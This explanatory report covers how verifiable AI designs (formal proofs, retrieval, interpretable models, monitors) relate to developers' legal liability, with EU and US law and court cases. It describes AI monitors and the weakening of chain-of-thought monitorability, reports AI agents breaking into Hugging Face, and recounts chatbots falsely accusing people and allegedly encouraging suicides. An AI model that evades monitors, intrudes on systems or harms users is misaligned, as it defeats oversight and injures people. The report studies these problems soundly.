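Until recently, proofs about software were too expensive for almost everyone. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert, a verified compiler from 2005, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. Tolmach and Klaus note that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, took years of expert work. A few such projects reached ordinary users. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes a verified encryption library that researchers and doctoral students wrote over many years and that runs in Firefox and Linux.

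AI changed the cost of formal verification in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The project also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), an average of nearly 1.5 million lines per library.

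In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AI agents had proved the core protections of the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. The proof covers the machine instructions that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler cannot introduce an error afterward. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the announcement gives a figure of over three million. At CompCert's pace of 14,000 lines per person-year, 6.5 million lines would have taken 464 person-years. AI-written proofs are probably wordier, so this comparison overstates the reduction in labor, but the reduction is still enormous.

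The Signal proof found no new flaws in the code it covered, which could mean either that the code was sound or that the method could not detect flaws. To find out, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into test programs. Schneier (2026) reports in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* that the system identified the known flaws and showed that the code could not pass verification.

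AI agents can also write new software together with its proof, instead of proving things about existing software. *who watches the watchers*, a programmer's blog post, describes ten agents that built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. This approach may be more useful to a developer worried about liability, because the agents can choose a structure that is easy to prove.

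### What the proofs leave out

The human work has shifted from the proof to the specification. People never have to read the 6.5 million lines of the Signal proof, but they have to trust about 26,000 lines that define security and describe the processor. Reviewing those lines would take an expert 260 hours at 100 lines an hour. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same shift on a smaller project, where writing definitions clear enough for people to audit took more effort than writing the proofs.

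AI is less good at writing formal descriptions of real software. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading models' descriptions scored near 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the actual code. When the testers asked Claude to describe a particular program for keeping databases in sync, it returned more or less the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the program. Translating code with fixed, tested rules or working directly on machine instructions avoids much of this problem.

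Every proof also covers only certain code and conditions. According to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the Signal proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or attacks that exploit clues such as timing. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that Anthropic's proofs apply to a type of processor and a system library that most users of the 123 libraries do not have. The more common combination, which Leip's team had to analyse, is harder to work with because the code can be much longer. A routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions there, compared with 14 in the simpler setting.

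Bugs outside the boundary can still hurt users. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of one verified encryption library, describes how a fault in a component the library depended on caused wrong outputs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He adds that CompCert and seL4 had bugs despite years of expert review, and that AI has increased the number of proofs far beyond what experts can review.

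Within the boundary it covers, a proof can remove a whole class of failure. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70 percent of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of the computer's memory. A proof that rules these out could prevent most of such a company's security flaws. The reduction in risk therefore depends on how many injuries come from failures that somebody can specify.

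### Can anyone prove how an AI system will behave?

These results all concern ordinary software. A trained neural network is also a program, but its instructions are simple arithmetic, and reading them doesn't reveal what the network will do. Katz and colleagues (2017) used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of small networks designed to warn aircraft of collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons that could each be on or off, giving 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex avoided checking most of them, but the number of combinations doubles with every added neuron, and a large language model has vastly more neurons.

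Another obstacle, besides size, is that nobody can write a formal specification of good medical advice, because whether advice is good depends on what happens to the patient. Keles similarly argues that a database has a precise definition of correct behaviour, but the parts of software closest to users do not.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system will stay within the specification, or that the chance of breaking it is below some limit. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme with a similar approach.

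The guarantee can be no better than the world model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model is seriously wrong. The proof then supports an upper limit of about 1 percent on the chance of a disaster, and better proofs would hardly lower it.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon have world models good enough for the most serious threats. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a detailed and accurate simulation of the human body. The 46 percent score for descriptions of software supports his doubts, because software is fully written down and so should be easier to describe than the human body.

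The proposal is more convincing in narrow settings. The formal driving rules work because speed, distance and braking account for most of what matters in a rear-end collision. Similar rules might work for an AI system that runs a warehouse or balances a power grid, and the system could switch to a simpler controller when its sensor readings don't match the world model. So if liability pushed developers toward this approach, it would probably do so first in industrial control, and general-purpose chatbots would be about the last to follow.

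### Systems that people can inspect or stop

People can monitor an AI system even when nobody can prove in advance how it will behave. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well people can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether that matches what they intended. Developers commonly use a second AI system as the monitor, which reads the first system's actions and written reasoning and can block an action or alert a person.

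Monitoring takes little computing power but can take a lot of staff time. Suppose that AI agents at a bank take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take staff about 50 hours a day. The bank could flag fewer actions, but it would miss more of the harmful ones.

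Some models need no monitor because people can read them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Rudin (2019) argues that simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. In her example, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that may draw on more than 130 factors. For decisions like these, developers would lose almost no accuracy by switching to the verifiable design, so even a small liability cost for opaque models should be enough to make them prefer it.

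Verifiable designs are much harder to build for language. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all of their internal connections set to zero. Researchers could trace how these models did simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. But the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $10 million to train, a sparse one of the same ability would cost at least $1 billion. No plausible liability rule would offset that extra cost, so this design needs a research breakthrough before developers could switch to it.

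*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different design, called "Scientist AI", that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part would propose theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI could also guard an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

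Outsiders could test such a system's probabilities. If it gave 10,000 actions a 1 percent chance of harm, about 100 of them should cause harm. The test works poorly for rare disasters, because too few happen to check the probabilities against. A system without goals is also less useful to a customer who wants an agent to book flights. Someone could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, which is still at the research stage.

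### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors can read this text, although developers did not adopt the method to make models easier to check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this opportunity for monitoring fragile and asks developers to consider how their design choices would affect it.

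Several of the properties that monitors depend on have since been weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

Unwritten reasoning seems to be closely tied to improvements in the models themselves. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more reasoning without writing it down when their base model predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes also increase unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives the example of a looped model, which can run its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a word.

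This means a developer could lose written reasoning simply by improving its models, which isn't true of the other designs. Keeping it might mean giving up some ability, and the loss would grow as opaque models improved. In the earlier example, if the profit gap grew from 0.05 to 0.15, the H at which research on the verifiable design starts would rise from 0.625 to 1.875. A liability rule strong enough this year might therefore be too weak in two years.

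Researchers may be able to slow the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. If a reader would otherwise give even odds to "approve" and "refuse", reasoning that makes the answer certain provides one bit of information, while reasoning that would look the same either way provides none. Monitoring improved in all three models they tested, which they had first made harder to monitor. Because these models were built for the experiment, the result shows that spending on this problem can produce progress, but not that it would be enough for frontier models.

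The other option is to look inside the model. Interpretability researchers once hoped to explain neural networks completely, which would have made them fully inspectable. Two leading teams have since turned to more immediate work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced the change at Google DeepMind, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced it at Anthropic. Lindsey's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because more of the models' thinking happens without appearing in the text. Worry about the models redirected this research toward tools for checking AI without a new liability rule.

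### Which of these are integrated changes?

Most of the families include both end-of-pipe fixes and integrated changes. For example, adding links to a finished chatbot's answers is an end-of-pipe fix, while building the chatbot to answer only from retrieved passages is an integrated change. Similarly, a developer can put a proven checker around an opaque controller or prove the controller's own code. End-of-pipe fixes are usually cheaper and available sooner, so a moderate rise in liability would probably produce more of those first. The integrated designs available now are retrieval, proofs of conventional software, and simple models for structured data. No integrated design yet matches the ability of a general-purpose language model at a similar price.

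| Design | What people can check | Risk removed | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval-grounded** | | | | |
| Links added to a finished chatbot (end-of-pipe) | Whether a source supports a statement | Little, unless readers open the links | Readers' time | In wide use |
| Answers built from retrieved passages (integrated) | The same, for the whole answer | 17–33% hallucinations in 2024 legal tests, against 43% without retrieval | Readers' time; weak outside the document collection | In wide use |
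| **Formally verified** | | | | |
| Proven checker around an opaque system (end-of-pipe) | Whether each action obeys a written rule | Breaches of that rule, if the sensors are right | Extra sensing; more cautious behaviour | In use for driving |
| Software with its own proof (integrated) | Whether the code meets its specification | Every failure the specification rules out | Expert review of the specification | Usable for libraries and protocols |
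| Proofs about effects on the world (integrated) | Whether behaviour is safe within a world model | No more than the world model's accuracy allows | A detailed model of each setting | Research |
| **Inspectable and controllable** | | | | |
| Logs, monitors and human approval (end-of-pipe) | Actions and written reasoning | Depends on the monitor, and written reasoning is weakening | Staff time on false alarms | In wide use |
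| Simple readable models (integrated) | Every rule the model applies | Hidden errors in the rules, if someone reads them | Little for structured data | In use |
| Readable language models and Scientist AI (integrated) | Internal steps, or stated theories and probabilities | Not yet measured | 100–1,000 times the computing for sparse models; Scientist AI unknown | Research |

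## What liability do AI developers face now, and how have they responded?

Some verifiable designs are ready to use, so a large enough H could already be moving research toward them. But H is still hard for most developers to estimate. In the United States, injured people mostly rely on ordinary state tort law, which courts have only begun to apply to chatbots. The European Union's stricter rules start on December 9, 2026.

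### Europe: software becomes a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes clear that software is a product, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. A company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer and is strictly liable if a defect in the system injures someone.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim, so a company cannot use it if an agent deletes its database. Financial loss alone is not covered, so Moffatt could not have used it to recover his air fare. In a larger example from ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear any losses from its AI agent, and the directive does not make the seller of an agent pay for lost money.

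Product liability is harder to apply to wrong advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was hurt after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble keeps this distinction by excluding information from the definition of a product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court could treat it as information or as the output of a defective program. For a retrieval-grounded system, the ruling might depend on whether the mistake was in the source document or in the system's summary of it.

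A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An older product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's verifiable design would put less pressure on opaque systems than it might under the American test for design defects. Expectations could still rise as verifiable designs become common. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

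Suppose a hospital software firm builds a dosing tool on another company's language model, and a defect in the model injures a patient. The patient can claim full damages from either company, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. If the model were free, open-source software from a non-commercial project, only the software firm would be liable. A developer also remains responsible for as long as it can update its product, which covers almost any model that runs on its own servers. It therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that a later update introduced the fault.

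Each EU country has to write these rules into its own law by December 9. As of September, three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had draft laws, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who defend companies in such cases. They also found differences between countries, such as Finland's decision to keep denying manufacturers the defence for undiscoverable defects. Germany published its law on October 27, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to use the old national law for the time being.

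The directive covers only products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, so the first judgments are probably years away. Its effect on research will also take time to appear, though developers may already be preparing for the directive.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue under negligence-type rules. It would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right said the EU's existing AI Act was enough.

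Part of that debate is about who should be responsible when AI agents cause harm during testing, a question Jahangir (2026) raises in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* The product directive may not cover such harm, because it applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. According to Stanciuc, Altman raised the idea after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in the summer of 2026.

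### The United States: state law and rival bills

The United States has no federal liability law for AI, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would either expand or limit developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system, if the developers publish technical information about it. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act and the duty of care proposed by Senate negotiators, both from 2026, are closer to the AI LEAD Act.

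De Chiara and colleagues' reasoning suggests that the RISE Act would favour tools that professionals can check, and the published information might help them compare systems. The AI LEAD Act would reward accuracy, including for consumers who never check anything.

Congress could also stop states from making their own rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Only a federal statute, not the order itself, could override them, and the statute's wording would determine whether it also blocked ordinary tort claims. If Congress blocked those claims without requiring in their place the kind of full review that *Riegel* depends on for medical devices, developers would lose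 one reason to improve their designs.

The two best-known state laws on advanced AI give injured people no right to compensation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The act bars private lawsuits over violations.

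A breach of such a law could still serve as evidence in a negligence claim. But California keeps the incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries, so the reports may do little to raise H, like the FDA's hidden device reports.

A less well-known California law, SB 243, does provide compensation. Since January 2026, it has applied to companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind users they know to be children that the chatbot is a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Operators can comply by adding reminders and filters, so the law encourages those measures rather than changes to the underlying model.

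### What the chatbot cases decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay for a mistake made by a chatbot it had deployed. But the decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt did not sue whoever built the chatbot.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI without a trial. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary it produced included a false claim that the suit accused the host, Mark Walters, of embezzling money. The journalist had the real complaint, soon realised that the accusation was false and did not publish it. The court found that OpenAI had warned users about errors, that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor any loss. It also refused to treat releasing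 a chatbot that makes mistakes as negligent in itself.

That reasoning makes warnings valuable to developers, and they cost almost nothing. In the earlier example, a warning that halved H from 1 to 0.5 would bring H below the level at which research on the verifiable design starts. But the ruling comes from a trial court in one state, and the false answer did no damage. A warning might protect a developer much less if a patient had taken a wrong dose on an AI's advice.

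In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which put Google in roughly DuPont's position. The parties had settled by January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

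If other courts make the same distinction, lawsuits will concentrate on features around the model, such as age checks and parental controls. It would be harder to sue over the model's output, where a verifiable design would make the most difference.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI designed it in a way that made users dependent on it. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. The claims had not reached a jury by the end of 2025. The case raises a question left open in *Garcia* about whether the way a developer trains its own model can be a design defect.

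Similar suits have continued. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports one alleging that Google's Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. The verdict against Tesla remains a rare example of an American jury making a company pay damages for the design of a partly autonomous system.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, and the case could end early if the nonprofits cannot. If they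 win, the court can order a company to stop or to return money, but it cannot award damages.

A victory for the plaintiffs would therefore work as a research ban rather than as liability. Gans objects that research bans let people keep using the harmful version they already have, but this objection is weaker here because the plaintiffs are mainly worried about models that do not exist yet. But the order they want would apply equally to research on opaque and verifiable systems if both were advanced enough.

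### What companies changed

Companies have changed their products since these disputes began, in some cases within weeks. The causes listed in this table are judgments based on timing and company statements.

| Change | Kind | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI search tools link answers to sources (from 2023) | End-of-pipe or integrated | Customers and competition |
| Microsoft and others promise to cover customers' copyright claims (from 2023) | Indemnity, often tied to filters | Business customers' fear of lawsuits |
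| Character.AI adds clearer disclaimers and pop-ups about suicide prevention (2024) | Warning and end-of-pipe | The *Garcia* suit and publicity |
| OpenAI adds parental controls (September 2025) | End-of-pipe | The *Raine* suit and publicity |
| OpenAI retrains ChatGPT's model to respond better to distress (October 2025) | Integrated | The same, with regulators' attention |
| Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chat (November 2025) | Partial withdrawal | Regulators, publicity and lawsuits |
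| OpenAI estimates users' ages and restricts likely minors (2026) | End-of-pipe | Regulators and lawsuits |

The parental controls followed a lawsuit most closely. OpenAI announced them a week after the Raines sued and launched them within five weeks of the suit. They let a parent set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. But the suit was front-page news, and before the launch, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children and Adam's father testified to the Senate. As with the Ford Pinto, it is hard to separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the publicity it created.

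Character.AI took much longer to exclude teenagers. It banned them a year after Garcia sued, and attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. The day before the announcement, senators had proposed a law against companion chatbots for children. Like DuPont, Character.AI responded to a risk by giving up some of its customers. When *Moffatt* made the news in 2024, reporters noticed that Air Canada's chatbot was no longer on its website, although the airline may have removed it for other reasons.

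OpenAI's retraining is the clearest integrated change on the list. The company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and estimated that the new model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations. If that estimate is right, r fell considerably. But the estimate is OpenAI's own, and a worried parent can't check the new model any better than the old one. Liability, or the publicity around it, seems to have led to research on a safer model but not a more verifiable one.

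Links to sources are the only item in the table that makes an answer easier to check, and they predate the lawsuits over deaths. Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed them when it launched in February 2023, a year before the *Moffatt* decision. People using a search engine expect to reach websites, so customer expectations explain the links better than liability does.

In September 2023, Microsoft offered customers an indemnity, promising to pay if they were sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, provided they kept its filters switched on. This gave customers a financial reason to use an end-of-pipe fix. Such indemnities generally cover copyright claims but not injuries. Terms of use usually shift costs to users instead. OpenAI's standard consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Such a cap doesn't make anyone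 safer, and under the EU directive it would not limit an injured person's claim.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the app if it found no buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued over children who died or harmed themselves.

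Liability probably was not the main reason for Character.AI's bankruptcy. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports figures from the chief executive's court declaration, which *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so at that rate of spending it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month, before legal costs.

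The bankruptcy shows how liability can weaken when a firm cannot pay damages. A filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with claims must then share what is left with other creditors. Google had more to lose. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Google paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal that also brought the startup's founders back to Google, and that Garcia sued Google a few weeks later. Holding a wealthy partner liable can preserve the incentive to prevent harm, as long as the partner has some control over the design.

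Before it failed, the company also stopped developing its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run, and adapted models that others had released. Less of its work then went into the basic design. Bot Mutiny quotes the chief executive listing the switch among measures to reduce spending, so it is not evidence that lawsuits changed the direction of research. But it suggests that a struggling developer may have neither the money nor the staff for an integrated change, however much liability it faces.

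### Lawyers and doctors

Professionals who use AI also face penalties already. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT for a court filing that cited six nonexistent cases. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in 2025 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented. By late 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had found more than 500 such decisions worldwide, though many involved people representing themselves.

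Courts impose these fines as punishment, separate from any compensation a client might claim. The fines fall on the deployer, and they are small. Suppose one AI-assisted brief in a thousand leads to a $5,000 fine. The average fine is then $5 a brief, while half an hour of checking costs $150 for a lawyer who charges $300 an hour. Fines alone would not make checking worthwhile, so lawyers' main reason to check has to be the threat to their reputation and licence. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama observed that fines and embarrassment had evidently not stopped the problem, and she removed three lawyers from the case.

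The sanctions probably helped to sell tools with checkable citations, but research on those tools had already begun. LexisNexis released Lexis+ AI four months after the *Mata* fine and advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations, but it had announced the product before the invented cases became news. Within a week of the fine, Thomson Reuters agreed to pay $650 million for Casetext, whose legal assistant ties its answers to real cases. A purchase of that size takes more than a few days to arrange. Both companies had sold databases of real cases for decades, so linking AI to them was an obvious step.

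Better tools have not ended the problem either. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms had to pay $31,100 after about nine of the 27 citations in a brief turned out to be wrong. Their lawyers had used Westlaw and Casetext's assistant alongside Google's Gemini, so they could have checked every case, but they did not.

Doctors face malpractice claims if they follow bad advice from an AI system. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors are responsible for decisions they make with the help of AI. Courts have decided few such cases, so doctors know little about how much liability they face.

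Demand for source-linked tools has nevertheless grown quickly in medicine. OpenEvidence, a search tool that answers doctors' questions with links to medical journals, was valued at $3.5 billion when it raised money in July 2025 and at $12 billion six months later. Fear of malpractice suits may be part of the reason, but the tool is also free for doctors and saves them time, and medical training teaches them to look for published evidence. Nobody has done a study of AI tools comparable to Galasso and Luo's study of damage caps.

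No published study appears to have measured AI research or investment before and after a change in liability. Frey and colleagues' work on AI patents comes closest, but it concerns privacy law. The EU directive may make such a study possible. Researchers could compare AI for uses where errors injure people, such as medicine, which the directive covers, with AI for uses where errors mostly cost money, such as finance, which it largely leaves out. If liability redirects research, verifiable designs should spread faster in the first group after December 2026, though researchers would have to account for concurrent changes in medical regulation. Comparing countries that adopted the directive early with those that adopted it late would probably reveal little, because developers sell the same systems across Europe.

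## Does a checkable design help its developer in court?

A verifiable system leaves records that an opaque one does not, and those records can raise or lower H, the expected cost of an injury.

Suppose a hospital's dosing system stores each calculation with its sources, and the developer keeps its test results. After an overdose, the developer can use these records to prove that it tested the system carefully, or that a nurse entered the wrong weight. The patient's lawyer can use the same records to find a faulty step, or to prove that the developer saw the fault in testing and released the system anyway.

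Gaps in what a developer documents can also become evidence. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy blog, law professor Eugene Volokh explains that a company can better answer a negligence claim if it considered a risk and looked into alternative designs, even ones it rejected. But he points out that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech, self-harm and attack planning without mentioning defamation. In a 2007 California case he cites, a manufacturer's failure to consider one kind of injury counted as evidence about whether its design was defective.

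Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts treat an AI system's safety features as evidence of how much care its makers took. This evidence could help either side.

Without a good record, people may rely on an AI system's account of its own behavior. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware, alleging that its chatbots repeatedly accused him of crimes he had not committed. Google does not contend that the accusations were true. To show how far they spread, Starbuck relies partly on a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The chatbot could have invented that number too. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, nevertheless let the case proceed. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she also refused to disregard the chatbot's theory about deliberate bias at Google before the parties had exchanged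 evidence. A reliable log could show how many people saw the accusations, which might greatly help Google's defense or seriously damage it.

### One overdose, two systems

The dosing program described earlier gives a 20-kilogram child 660 milligrams instead of 300 if a nurse enters the weight in pounds. An error in the program could produce the same overdose. Suppose the child's parents sue the developer.

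If the system is verifiable, the record contains the weight the nurse entered. If it was 44, the developer will probably win, unless the parents persuade the court that the system should have flagged that weight. If it was 20, the system made the error and the developer will lose. The burden of proof hardly matters, because the record shows what happened.

If the system is opaque and keeps no record of the weight or the calculation, neither side can prove whether the system was at fault. Under the ordinary burden of proof, the parents have to show that the system was at fault, so the developer wins even if its system made the error. If the law instead presumes fault, the developer has to disprove it, so the developer loses even if the nurse made the mistake.

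The effect on research depends on many such cases. Suppose 100 overdoses each cause $100,000 of harm. System errors caused 60 and nurses caused 40. Suppose also that a 60 percent likelihood is too low to prove a claim but high enough to trigger the presumption.

| Damages, $ million | Ordinary burden | Presumption against the opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque system | 0 | 10 |
| Verifiable system with as many errors | 6 | 6 |
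| Verifiable system with 15 errors instead of 60 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The developer of the opaque system pays no damages under the ordinary burden of proof, so even a design that prevents three-quarters of the errors looks like a bad investment. Under the presumption, keeping records would save the developer $4 million, even if the system became no safer.

Legal fees could change this. If a case involving an opaque system costs $30,000 to defend, and good records cut that to $5,000, then under the ordinary burden of proof the opaque system costs $3 million and the safer verifiable one about $1.8 million. The verifiable system with no reduction in errors would still cost more, at $6.5 million. Keeping records without improving safety therefore saves a developer money only if the law penalises developers who lack them.

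### When European courts will presume a defect

Under the European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person bears the ordinary burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the person has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. They can also order the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which should be easier with a system built for people to check.

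The court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link.

A further presumption applies even when the developer has disclosed everything it has. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but only with evidence.

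The complexity rule is the most likely to favour verifiable designs. A developer that never kept logs may avoid the presumption for failing to disclose, because it has no logs to withhold. But its customers will find it easier to argue that proof is excessively difficult. The EU's AI Act also requires logging for high-risk systems, and a missing log might trigger the presumption for breaching safety rules if a court accepts that logging is meant to prevent the injury.

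How much this shifts H depends on what courts accept as "likely", because the directive sets no percentage. Earlier rulings suggest they may be fairly generous to claimants. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. A high error rate in the developer's own tests could support a similar argument against every copy of an AI model.

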